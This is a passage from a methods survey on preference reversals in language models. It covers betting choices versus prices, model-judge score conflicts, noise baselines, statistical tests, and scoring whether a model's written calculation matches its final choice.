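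### Running the calls

The choice and the two prices should each come from a separate call, so that the model cannot adjust a price to match a choice already in its context.

Each bet should appear first in half of the choice calls, because the order of the options can affect a model's choice. In a test of attitudes to unknown probabilities, Tak and colleagues found that one version of the Olmo3-7B model was mostly following the order of the options, which made it look neutral. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices, also found strong order effects in many smaller models. The problem seems smaller with reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues found insensitive to the order of the options.

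Balancing the order of the bets cancels this bias in the average but doesn't remove it. A model that always takes the first option will pick each bet half the time, as would a model with no preference between the bets. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) is named after this problem. The tester should report the choice shares separately for each order.

Varying the format guards against mistaking an effect of the wording for a preference. The LessWrong study wrote probabilities as decimals in one format and as fractions in another. A third format described the choice in terms of ownership, making it more like the selling question, in which the model already owns the bet. Studies should also vary the paraphrase and the language. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found that its estimates varied widely across paraphrases. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put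 18 dilemmas to eight models in Korean and in English. Between the two languages, the probability of a given choice moved by about 0.2 on average, and two to six of the preferred answers flipped.

Collecting the answers can also introduce errors. In a pilot for *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), only 68% of one reasoning model's responses contained a usable number when the limit was 400 tokens, compared with 100% when it was 2,000. A low limit removes the answers that took the most reasoning, and these may not be a random sample. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) took the last number in each response as the answer, until an audit showed that Grok 4.3 sometimes answered first and then explained, so the last number was not its answer. Keeping the full responses and rereading some by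 hand can help catch such errors.

### What four models did

The LessWrong study put these questions to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. It used 36 pairs, including the dominance checks, and asked three questions about each pair in each of three formats. With ten samples of each combination, the total was 25,920 calls.

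Its main measure is an inconsistency rate. Let *c* be the share of choice calls in which the model picks the P-bet, and *v* the probability that it prices the P-bet above the D-bet, with ties counted as half. The rate is

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

The first term is the probability of the classic reversal, choosing the P-bet and pricing the D-bet higher. The second is the probability of the opposite conflict. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight calls out of ten, prices the P-bet higher 30% of the time, and prices the two bets equally 10% of the time. Then *c* is 0.8, *v* is 0.35, and the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The study counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, so that rounding would not be mistaken for a preference.

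The rate is 0 if choices and prices always agree and 1 if they always disagree, but values in between need care. A model that always chooses the P-bet and prices the two bets identically scores 0.5, even though its prices never rank the bets the other way. The split by direction is therefore more informative than the total. These are the averages across the four models for the main format, with probabilities as decimals:

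| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the D-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the D-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |

A model answering at random would also have a total of about 48.4%, but its answers would divide equally between the two directions, whereas here the classic direction was four times as common as the other. Subtracting the second row from the first gives *c* − *v*, which is how much more often the models chose the P-bet than priced it higher. This gap was 29.4 percentage points at the lowest settings and 20.1 points at the highest. More reasoning reduced both kinds of conflict by roughly similar proportions, so the classic kind remained about four fifths of the total.

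The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so they could evidently read the bets and name sensible prices. Their choices and prices conflicted more often when one bet offered a better probability and the other a bigger prize.

All four models were more consistent at their highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. More deliberation may have reduced reversals, but the models also wrote about ten times as much visible text at the highest settings (452 tokens on average, compared with 47), which could have helped by itself. Longer answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini's consistency improved even though its visible answers became slightly shorter (48 tokens, down from 52).

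The study's author registered the plan in advance, balanced the display order exactly and interleaved the calls to different companies' models. No model refused to answer, and the author did not repeat the calls that produced the nine unreadable answers. The classic component at the highest settings, 25.4%, is close to the share of reversals among Grether and Plott's students, but the similarity means little because the models' figure pairs answers from independent calls and so includes some sampling noise.

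The study also left out the sure amount that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used, so it cannot show whether the D-bet's price was too high. No one appears to have published a replication on later models.

### Two dollar questions about the same flights

Ford and colleagues provide the closest evidence from newer models, although their test involved no gambling. In July 2026 they gave six models a short description of what a customer wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked about prices in two ways, in separate calls.

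One question named a single item and asked for the most the customer would pay. The other showed two offers with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the customer found the offers equally good. If the model values item *x* at U(*x*) and item *y* at U(*y*), and the listed prices are *p* and *q*, the answer to the second question should be

[U(*y*) − *q*] − [U(*x*) − *p*].

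Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $300 for one flight, listed at $220, and up to $420 for another, listed at $360. The first flight is $80 below the customer's limit and the second is $60 below, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good a deal. If the model estimates that it would have to be $50 cheaper, it still ranks the first flight higher, but the amount is inconsistent with its earlier estimates. If it estimates that the second flight could cost $15 more and still match the first, its ranking has reversed.

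Ford and colleagues gave each model 48 comparisons and collected 15 answers to every question. They counted a disagreement when the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates excluded zero. They counted a reversal only when both estimates were clearly different from zero and pointed to opposite offers.

| Model | Amounts disagree | Ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
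| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5 shows why both columns are needed. Its dollar amounts disagreed in 40 of the 48 comparisons, but its ranking reversed in only one. People who use the model to pick the better of two flights would rarely notice a problem, but if they used its dollar amounts to set a bid or a budget, the amounts would depend on how they asked the question.

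Reversals were much rarer in Ford and colleagues' study than in the LessWrong study, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Ford and colleagues did not design their pairs to set a probability against a prize, and their definition of a reversal excludes anything that could be sampling noise. They also found only one to six reversals per model.

They also checked whether any single set of values could reproduce all of a model's answers about one customer and one kind of item. Five models failed this test in all nine such groups of answers, and Qwen failed it in four. The best-fitting values typically missed by 2 to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotels, where the experimental design differed and the rooms ranged from half a star to five stars.

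Some of the inconsistency appeared within one type of question. Comparing two offers directly should give the same total as comparing them through a series of intermediate offers. When Ford and colleagues split a change in apartment size or travel time into two steps, the error averaged between 0.5 and 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it averaged between 10.5 and 36.2%. Small errors evidently add up, though the exact figures mean little because the test covered only four paths between offers.

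The analysis assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much they have already spent, which is not true for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also did not ask any real customers, so they cannot say which of the conflicting answers a customer would agree with.

### Options seen alone and options seen together

Ford and colleagues asked for answers in dollars in both questions, so a mismatch of units cannot explain why the answers conflict. The conflict might instead arise because one question shows a single item and the other shows two side by side. In the LessWrong study, the model also saw both bets when choosing but only one when pricing.

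Marks and Vollberg tested how much this matters, using ratings instead of prices. They asked models to rate how winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two models, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one after another with earlier ratings visible, and all in one list. The models also chose between even-odds gambles and sure amounts.

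To summarize the ratings, Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. At ρ = 1, ten times the money gives ten times the feeling. When the models rated each sum alone, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20, meaning they rated a £10 win only about one and a half times as good as a £1 win. When they could see earlier ratings, ρ rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. It reached 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated the sums in a single list, making the curve close to a straight line.

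The models' choices poorly matched the ratings they gave when they saw each sum alone. With ρ at 0.2, a sure £1 is worth more than an even chance of £10, because half of 10^0.2 is 0.79. Yet both models took the gamble in more than 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value. Eight of the nine chat models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, but their choices showed little of this imbalance.

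Marks and Vollberg then used each simulated participant's ratings to predict that participant's choices. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings never predicted choices better than a simple function of the money. For Kimi K2.5, the ratings beat that function only when the earlier ratings were visible, and even then they did no better than a money function fitted to each participant separately. So for these two models, reports of how good an outcome would feel were a poor guide to choices.

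The ratings also became more even-handed once the models could compare options, as they always can when choosing, so this result does not show that models keep separate values for ratings and choices. Asking for a list of ratings also changes the answer format, which might encourage a model to spread its ratings out, but the ratings moved in the same direction in the condition with one rating at a time. Some of the reversal in the price test may therefore come from pricing each bet alone. A tester can check this by adding calls that show both bets and ask for both prices.

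### Scores and verdicts from model judges

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models. Some ask the judge to score each answer separately, and others ask which of two answers is better. These tasks closely resemble pricing and choosing, and their results can conflict in the same way.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often scores on a five-point scale disagreed with direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the figure was 23.3%. This includes both reversals and cases where only one method gave a tie. If two answers both score 4 but the judge prefers one in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict, even though a five-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference. Their standard procedure also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. A judge that favours whichever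 answer comes first would therefore produce ties, which conflict with any unequal scores.

The conflicts fell to 14.9% when Wang and colleagues resolved ties better and used finer scores, calculated by averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. More than a third of the original figure therefore came from how they had recorded the judgments. The models are old, but the lesson also applies to studies of bets, which should allow prices in cents and report ties separately from true reversals.

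*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdicts look decisive even though its average scores for the two answers barely differ. Forcing a choice can turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous result. A model might likewise choose the P-bet every time because it is a few cents better, and a large gap between its choice shares and its prices would then exaggerate the conflict.

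### Why a model might reverse

The obvious possible explanation is scale compatibility, meaning that a dollar prize gets extra weight when the question is about dollars. It fits the direction of the LessWrong results and the low rate on the dominance checks, where probability and prize don't favor different options. But other explanations fit these results too.

Models' training data includes a great deal about preference reversals, so a model might recognize a P-bet and a D-bet as a textbook example. Changing the prize to $10.04 does little to prevent this. A model that recognizes the experiment could reproduce the famous pattern or avoid it, and which it does might differ between low and high reasoning settings.

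The LessWrong author also suggests that a model may switch between several ways of answering, each consistent by itself. Suppose a model sometimes answers like the risk-averse person in the opening section's table, who prices the P-bet at $6.40 and the D-bet at $1.60, and sometimes like the risk-seeking person, who prices them at $8.94 and $17.89. Each person always chooses the bet they price higher. But if the model answers like the risk-averse person in 80% of its choice calls and in only 35% of the calls that price the D-bet, it will choose the P-bet 80% of the time and price it higher 35% of the time. That gives an inconsistency rate of 0.59, the same as in the example above.

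This account describes the pattern but doesn't fully explain why the bold mode is more common in pricing. Scale compatibility could be the reason, and so could the habits of models that calculate. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximize expected value when nobody tells them what to aim for, and most of Marks and Vollberg's models took the sure amount when it had the same expected value as the gamble. A model with both habits would price each bet at its expected value and choose the safer one when the values were close. If the D-bet's expected value were 50 cents higher and the model treated that as close enough to a tie, it would price the D-bet higher but choose the safer bet, which is a classic reversal. This may explain some of the conflict that remains at high reasoning settings. Breaking down the LessWrong results by which bet had the higher expected value would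 help show how much.

Another possibility is that models copy what people are reported to do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This shows only that people prefer more money to less. GPT-4o nevertheless concluded in every session that people prefer Tenits, and both models became more willing to accept a sure sum when it was in the favoured currency. The effect shrank but did not disappear when choosing the favoured currency would have halved the expected payoff.

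Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models the abstracts of real papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With no abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. That weight rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human average of 1.96, and was 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's weight moved in the same direction but much less. In another test with invented results, the models followed an experiment on 43 people about as closely as one on 10,583.

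These results show that describing human behaviour in the prompt can shift a model's choices. They are weaker evidence that models pick up biases from such descriptions during training. The prompt with the abstracts also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the paper was partly following instructions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that models learn these biases in training. It found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. If imitation causes preference reversals, making models larger will not necessarily eliminate them.

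### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would vary three features of the LessWrong design independently. It would ask for some values in dollars and others as a probability of winning a fixed prize, as Shubatt and Yang did with people. It would present some bets in the classic form and disguise others, for example as sales leads with different chances of success. It would also show only one bet for some valuations and both bets for others.

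| Explanation | Values given as probabilities | Disguised bets | Both bets in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | Reversal shrinks or disappears | Little change | Little change |
| Recognition of a textbook task | Unclear | Large change | Unclear |
| Pricing each bet alone | Little change | Little change | Reversal shrinks |
| Imitation of people | Reversal shrinks, as it does in people | Persists if people reverse there too | Unclear |

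With 28 pairs and ten samples of each prompt, this would take 560 choices, 2,240 valuations of single bets and 1,120 joint valuations. That is 3,920 calls for each combination of model and reasoning setting, compared with 3,240 in the LessWrong study.

The same data would help to test for a mixture of response modes, in which a model switches between a cautious and a bold way of answering. If it does, its prices for the D-bet should form two clusters, as $1.60 and $17.89 would in the example. If it instead gives the prize a little more weight when pricing, the prices should form one cluster that is too high. Ten samples are too few to distinguish these patterns clearly, so the tester should draw a hundred or more for a handful of pairs.

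Scale compatibility and imitation are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because people's reversals also shrink when they answer in probabilities, and a model that imitated people well would show the same pattern. One test for imitation, borrowed from Yechiam and Tarabeih, is to put an invented report in the prompt saying that people price the P-bet higher. If the model's prices follow the report, imitation can at least influence them. Testing whether imitation produced the reversal in the first place would require comparing two otherwise identical models, only one of which was trained on text about how people bet.

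## Telling a reversal from random variation

A language model's answers vary from call to call, so its choices and prices will sometimes conflict even if its preferences are stable. To interpret the inconsistency rates in the four-model betting study, a tester needs to know how much conflict random variation alone could produce, and in which direction.

### The least disagreement the shares allow

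As before, *c* is the share of choice calls in which the model picks the P-bet, and *v* is the probability that it prices the P-bet higher, counting ties as half. The inconsistency rate is calculated by randomly pairing choices and prices from separate calls, and a different pairing would give a different rate.

The lowest possible rate is easy to derive. Let *a* be the share of pairings with the classic conflict (choose the P-bet, price the D-bet higher) and *b* the share with the opposite conflict. Then *c* equals *a* plus the share in which both answers favour the P-bet, and *v* equals *b* plus that same share. Subtracting gives *c* − *v* = *a* − *b*. Neither *a* nor *b* can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the gap between them:

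*a* + *b* ≥ |*c* − *v*|.

Three cases show why a tester needs both the rate and the bound.

| Behaviour | *c* | *v* | Classic conflict | Opposite conflict | Inconsistency rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the P-bet equally under both procedures | 0.70 | 0.70 | 21% | 21% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Nearly always chooses the P-bet, prices it higher less reliably | 0.95 | 0.60 | 38% | 3% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
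| Chooses and prices at random | 0.50 | 0.125 | 44% | 6% | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The top two rows have almost the same inconsistency rate. In the top row, all of the conflict could come from the random pairing. In the middle row, at least 35% of pairings must conflict, yet most answers to both questions still favour the P-bet. A positive bound therefore proves that the two shares differ, but the two rankings can still be the same.

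The bottom row describes a model with no preferences, which chooses by coin flip and draws each price uniformly at random between zero and the bet's prize. For the usual bets (a P-bet of $10 with probability 0.8 and a D-bet of $40 with probability 0.2), the D-bet's price falls below $10 a quarter of the time, and in half of those cases the P-bet's price is higher. The P-bet is therefore priced higher in only 12.5% of comparisons, and classic conflicts outnumber opposite ones by seven to one. Random variation alone can produce the classic pattern because the D-bet's larger prize allows higher prices.

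Another limitation of the bound is that when the two prices come from separate calls, *v* depends on how the tester pairs them. In the random case, the most favourable pairing would raise *v* to 0.25 and lower the bound from 0.375 to 0.25.

Rearranging the formula for the inconsistency rate gives another useful check:

rate = ½ − 2(*c* − ½)(*v* − ½).

If choices and prices favour the same bet, the product is positive and the rate is below one half. For a single pair of bets, a rate above one half therefore means that choices and prices favour different bets.

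### How much noise explains in people

Whether noise could account for human reversals depends on the kind of error economists assume. Collins and James tested a model by Blavatskyy in which people sometimes choose the bet they like less, but never one that is worse in every respect. The model compares both bets with a common fallback, the best lottery that both bets at least match. For the usual two bets, the fallback is a 20% chance of $10. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing a bet is proportional to its margin, the amount by which its utility exceeds the fallback's. For a risk-neutral person, each bet has a margin of $8 − $2 = $6, so the person chooses each bet half the time. With square-root utility, the P-bet's margin is three times the D-bet's, so the person chooses the P-bet 75% of the time.

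Prices follow the same rule. The person states an amount drawn at random, and the chance that it falls below $5, for example, equals the chance that they would choose a sure $5 over the bet. The risk-neutral person then prices the D-bet higher 55% of the time. The model thus produces many conflicts, with classic reversals in 27.5% of cases and opposite reversals in 22.5%, a much more even split than in the experiments.

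Collins and James fitted a version of this model to 60 people who made 90 decisions each. When people gave prices in cash, the model predicted 20.6% classic reversals and 20.3% opposite ones, but the actual figures were 45.0% and 2.7%. It did much better when people answered in probabilities, predicting 22.9% and 9.6% against actual figures of 17.0% and 10.3%. Collins and James conclude that random choice explains the reversals that remain when people don't answer in dollars. The model's failure on cash prices is more convincing than its success on probabilities, because it missed badly despite being fitted to the same people's answers.

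O'Donoghue and colleagues assume less about where errors come from. In their model, each person has one stable preference, and errors are equally likely to push an answer in either direction. Choices may be more or less noisy than valuations. The model then predicts only that *c* and *v* fall on the same side of one half for each person. The middle row of the table fits this prediction, since a person who truly prefers the P-bet might choose almost without error but price carelessly.

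Averages over a group are harder to interpret. Suppose half the people slightly prefer the P-bet, always choose it, and price the two bets almost at random. The other half slightly prefer the D-bet, choose almost at random, and always price the D-bet higher. The group averages are then about 0.75 for *c* and 0.25 for *v*, which looks like a reversal although nobody's preference has changed. If errors are balanced but people can differ in any way, only a gap between *c* and *v* of more than one half rules out stable preferences.

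These distinctions change the conclusion drawn from a large body of evidence. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied three tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 newer ones.

| Test of stable preferences | Earlier experiments that fail | Newer experiments that fail |
|---|---|---|
| *c* is no higher than *v* | 56% | 56% |
| *c* and *v* are on the same side of one half | 20% | 12% |
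| *c* and *v* differ by no more than one half | 3% | 0% |

But the bottom two tests are lenient, so passing them is weak evidence of stability. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices and valuations, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of the 84 datasets.

A more direct way to deal with noise is to ask the same person many times. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked 184 people about two bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and each of eight sure amounts four times. The choices involving sure amounts showed roughly how much each bet was worth to them. Participants also stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider, with no mention of buying or selling.

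Loomes and Pogrebna found that only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the classic direction, when they inferred values from the repeated choices. The number rose to 118, with 117 in the classic direction, when they instead used the median of each person's stated values. Eighty-five people chose the P-bet all eight times even though their median stated value for the D-bet was above £12, the most the P-bet could pay.

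Loomes and Pogrebna argue that if noise caused the effect, taking medians should have removed most of it. That holds if errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but not if people priced at random, because random prices between zero and £50 have a median of £25. However, the stated values were too steady to be random. A typical person's four values for the D-bet had a standard deviation of £2.89, compared with about £14 for random prices. People's stated values for two different D-bets were also closely related (a rank correlation of 0.92), while their stated and inferred values for the same D-bet were barely related (0.17). People seem to have priced consistently, using a method that had little to do with how they chose.

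The same paper describes a problem with using a sure amount to find out which answer is out of line, as the earlier section on human experiments recommended. Suppose people are indifferent between the two bets but less certain what the D-bet is worth, and the tester offers a sum slightly above the value of both. Perhaps 27% would take the D-bet over the cash, and 7% would take the P-bet over it. Their choices would then form a cycle in the classic direction 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93 = 12.6% of the time and in the opposite direction 2.6% of the time, so transitive preferences with noise would look intransitive. Offering several amounts, several times each, avoids this mistake.

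### A null model with bounded errors

A null model describes what the data would look like if the effect were absent. In a reasonable null model for this case, the language model has a stable value for each bet but answers at random in some fraction of calls. A random choice is equally likely to be either bet, and a random price can fall anywhere between zero and the prize.

Suppose the model values the P-bet at $7.50 and the D-bet at $5.50, as a mildly risk-averse person might, and answers at random in 30% of calls. It picks the P-bet 85% of the time but prices it higher only 64% of the time. That gives 31% classic conflicts and 9.5% opposite ones, with a lower bound of about 0.21. The four real models, at their lowest settings, had 38.9% and 9.5%. A model that consistently prefers the P-bet but sometimes answers at random can therefore come fairly close to the published pattern.

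Comparing average prices would make the problem worse. In this example, the D-bet's average price is $9.85 and the P-bet's is $6.75, because a few random prices of $30 or more pull up the D-bet's average. The medians, $5.50 and $7.50, are in the correct order. A tester should therefore compare medians as well as averages, and plot the prices. Here the plot would show more than a fifth of the D-bet's prices scattered between $10 and $40.

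Dominance checks help show whether so much noise is plausible. If the same model faced an 80% chance of $10 and a 70% chance of $9 (worth about $5.80 to it), answering randomly in 30% of calls would produce an inconsistency rate of about 29%. A much lower rate means the model rarely answers randomly on easy pairs. It may answer randomly more often on hard pairs, so the tester should also estimate the noise from repeated answers to the main questions.

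If pricing errors are balanced, they pull *v* toward one half, so *v* should be lower than *c* on pairs where the model prefers the P-bet and higher than *c* on pairs where it prefers the D-bet. If prices instead favour the D-bet more than choices do on both kinds of pair, balanced errors cannot explain the difference. Bounded errors still could, so the tester needs to check the spread of prices.

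### Running the test

Ten calls per question are enough to estimate an average over many pairs, but not to tell whether a single pair is a reversal. The table below gives the uncertainty for a model with no preference, whose true *c* and *v* are both one half.

| Calls per question | Standard error of *c* | Standard error of *v* | Average measured \|*c* − *v*\| when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
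| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last column matters because sampling error always pushes an absolute value up from zero, and averaging the lower bound over many pairs does not remove this error. The signed gap, *c* − *v*, is the better main figure to report because averaging it does remove the error.

Ten prices for each bet allow 100 comparisons, but these comparisons are not independent. Treating them as independent would give *v* a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.13.

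To claim a reversal on a particular pair, the tester should show that *c* and *v* are clearly on opposite sides of one half. O'Donoghue and colleagues use this rule, testing each share at a one-sided 5% threshold. To pass an exact test at that threshold, at least nine of ten choice calls must go the same way, or at least 59 of 100. About 100 calls per question is a sensible target for pairs that the tester wants to discuss individually.

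A bootstrap is a convenient way to put error bars on the remaining results. It draws answers at random from those collected, with replacement, and recalculates the result thousands of times. Ford and colleagues used one when they tested whether a single set of values could fit a model's answers. They redrew answers within each question to estimate how large the misfit would be if variation between calls were the only cause. Making more calls reduces the misfit from this variation but not from a lasting disagreement between two questions.

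Resampling calls within each question measures the uncertainty for the bets in the study. To judge whether the result would hold for similar bets, the tester should resample whole pairs, keeping each pair's choices and prices together. A bootstrap fails when every answer is the same, since resampling ten P-bet choices out of ten always gives ten out of ten. The true share could still be as low as 74%, so an exact interval is better in that case. For the bounded-error model, the tester can simulate the experiment many times and count how often noise alone produces a signed gap at least as large as the observed one.

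Studies should report ties in a separate column, because ties can raise both the inconsistency rate and the lower bound without any real contradiction. The lower bound on the share of strict classic conflicts is the share of comparisons in which the D-bet's price is strictly higher, minus the share of choices that go to the D-bet, or zero if the result is negative. If the D-bet's price is higher in 60% of comparisons and the model chooses the D-bet 20% of the time, at least 40% must be strict conflicts. Studies should also report results with and without any tolerance for near-equal prices.

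Large studies will produce some reversals by chance. The four-model study had 672 combinations of main pair, model, setting and format. Testing each at the 5% level could yield up to 34 false positives on average. One remedy is to name a single main comparison in advance. When a study reports reversals for individual pairs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported reversals.

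Finally, the tester can ask all three questions in some conversations and count how often the choice conflicts with the pair of prices. The shares alone give only a range for this rate, which is 0 to 60% when *c* and *v* are both 0.7. Earlier answers can influence later ones, so the tester can begin half the conversations with the choice and a quarter with the price of each bet. The opening answers are then equivalent to answers from separate calls, and comparing them with the later answers shows how much the earlier questions mattered.

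### How much of the published evidence survives

The four-model study reported average lower bounds of 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. With ten calls per question, sampling error has inflated these figures somewhat. It does not inflate the signed gaps, which were 29.4 and 20.1 percentage points. The standard error of these average gaps from sampling is at most about two points. Even if the true gap varied between pairs of bets with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for similar bets would be only about six. The models therefore did favour the P-bet more when choosing than when pricing.

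It is much less certain whether they ranked the bets differently. The average inconsistency rates, 48.4% and 30.7%, are both below one half. If all pairs had behaved alike, the figures for the lowest settings would imply either *c* ≈ 0.82 and *v* ≈ 0.53, or *c* ≈ 0.47 and *v* ≈ 0.18. In both solutions, choices and prices favour the same bet. The pairs surely differed, and some may have had rates well above one half, but we can't tell how many from averages.

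The improvement with more reasoning is also ambiguous. In the bounded-error example, halving the share of random answers lowers classic conflicts from 31% to 18% and opposite ones from 9.5% to 6%. More reasoning might similarly have made the models answer less randomly without making their methods of choosing and pricing more alike. The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, which is evidence against heavy random answering in general, but not against extra noise on the harder pairs.

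Ford and colleagues' results are more reliable for amounts than for rankings. With 48 comparisons per model and 95% intervals, chance should produce two or three false disagreements about amounts, and every model had at least 20. A false reversal is rarer because it requires one estimate to be clearly wrong about which offer is better, which should happen at most 2.5% of the time, or about once in 48 comparisons. The single reversals by GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B could therefore be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8's six and Llama 3.3 70B's five probably are not, although some comparisons may share answers and so not be fully independent. The test also compares averages, so occasional extreme answers in one direction would count as a lasting disagreement.

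## Checking whether the written calculation predicts the choice

A model usually gives its calculation and its choice in the same answer, so the tester can compare them directly instead of randomly pairing answers from separate calls. Deciding which choice the calculation implies is harder, because choosing the bet with the lower expected value does not by itself contradict the calculation.

### Scoring an answer

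This check works better with the version in which the D-bet pays $50, because the expected values then differ, at $8 for the P-bet and $10 for the D-bet. The usual pair has equal expected values, so the tester would need an arbitrary rule for ties. Marks and Vollberg, for example, counted a tie as a prediction that the model would take the gamble.

For each answer, the scorer should record:

- the expected values the model wrote, if any, and whether they are correct
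- any decision rule it stated, such as "take the higher expected value" or "take the safer bet"
- the bet its reasoning concluded in favour of, if it reached a conclusion
- the bet it gave as its answer
- whether the calculation came before or after the answer.

Whoever identifies the conclusion should not see the final answer. A vague sentence is easy to read as supporting whichever bet the model picked.

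| | Choice matches the stated conclusion | Choice contradicts the stated conclusion | No conclusion stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expected values | No mismatch; risk aversion can explain a P-bet choice | Mismatch | No evidence of a mismatch; risk aversion can explain a P-bet choice |
| Wrong expected values | Arithmetic error only | Mismatch and arithmetic error | Arithmetic error only |

A model that writes "$8 and $10, but I prefer the likelier payoff" and takes the P-bet belongs in the top left cell. Taking the P-bet after writing "$8 and $10, so the D-bet is better" is a mismatch.

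The bottom row is easier to misread. Suppose the model miscalculates the D-bet's expected value as $5 and concludes that the P-bet is better. If it then answers "P-bet", its choice matches its reasoning, although the P-bet actually has the lower expected value. If it answers "D-bet", it contradicts its reasoning but happens to pick the bet with the higher expected value. A scorer who only compared choices with the true expected values would mark that answer correct and miss the mismatch.

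A model's conclusion can also contradict its calculation, even when its choice matches the conclusion. For example, a model might say that it will take the bet with the higher expected value, calculate $8 for the P-bet and $10 for the other bet, then conclude that the P-bet is better and choose it. The scorer should count these cases separately from those in which the choice contradicts the conclusion, because the error occurs at a different step.

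The mismatch rate should be a share of the answers that state a conclusion. If 60 out of 100 answers state one and the final choice contradicts it in 6 of those, the rate is 10%. The other 40 answers are not evidence of consistency.

Risk aversion can explain any single choice of the P-bet here, so the tester needs several pairs to check whether it does. The tester can, for example, raise the D-bet's prize in steps. Someone with square-root utility takes the P-bet until the D-bet's prize reaches $160, when the D-bet's expected value is four times the P-bet's. A model with a different attitude to risk would switch at a different prize, but apart from noise it should switch only once. If it takes the P-bet at $50, the D-bet at $60 and the P-bet again at $80, no stable attitude to risk explains its choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) similarly requires a fitted utility function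 to predict a model's choices accurately before anyone uses it to describe the model's attitude to risk.

### Calculating one answer and giving another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, came close to this kind of scoring, although they did not use bets with stated odds. Their task was a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between buttons that pay random rewards with unknown averages. They told Google's Gemma2 27B to follow a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the version the model wrote out, the score was

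average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for an untried button, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating any.

The prompt named the rule, so the model's attitude to risk cannot justify departing from it. Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games of 50 steps and counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. 87% of the calculations met this standard. In those cases, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction.

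Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, and Schmied and colleagues would count pressing it as following the algorithm. The 58% must therefore come entirely from steps where at least one button was still untried. At those steps, a calculation could count as correct simply because the model wrote that untried buttons score infinity. In the usual failure, the model wrote this and then pressed a button it had already tried.

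In the paper's example answer, the model gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. The blue score is wrong by the model's own formula, which gives about 1.58. The model then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. Its choice matched its conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its calculation, in which the untried buttons scored highest. Schmied and colleagues compared the calculated scores with the button pressed, but did not assess the conclusion in between. Their rates therefore cannot show how often the model misread its numbers and how often it ignored a correct conclusion.

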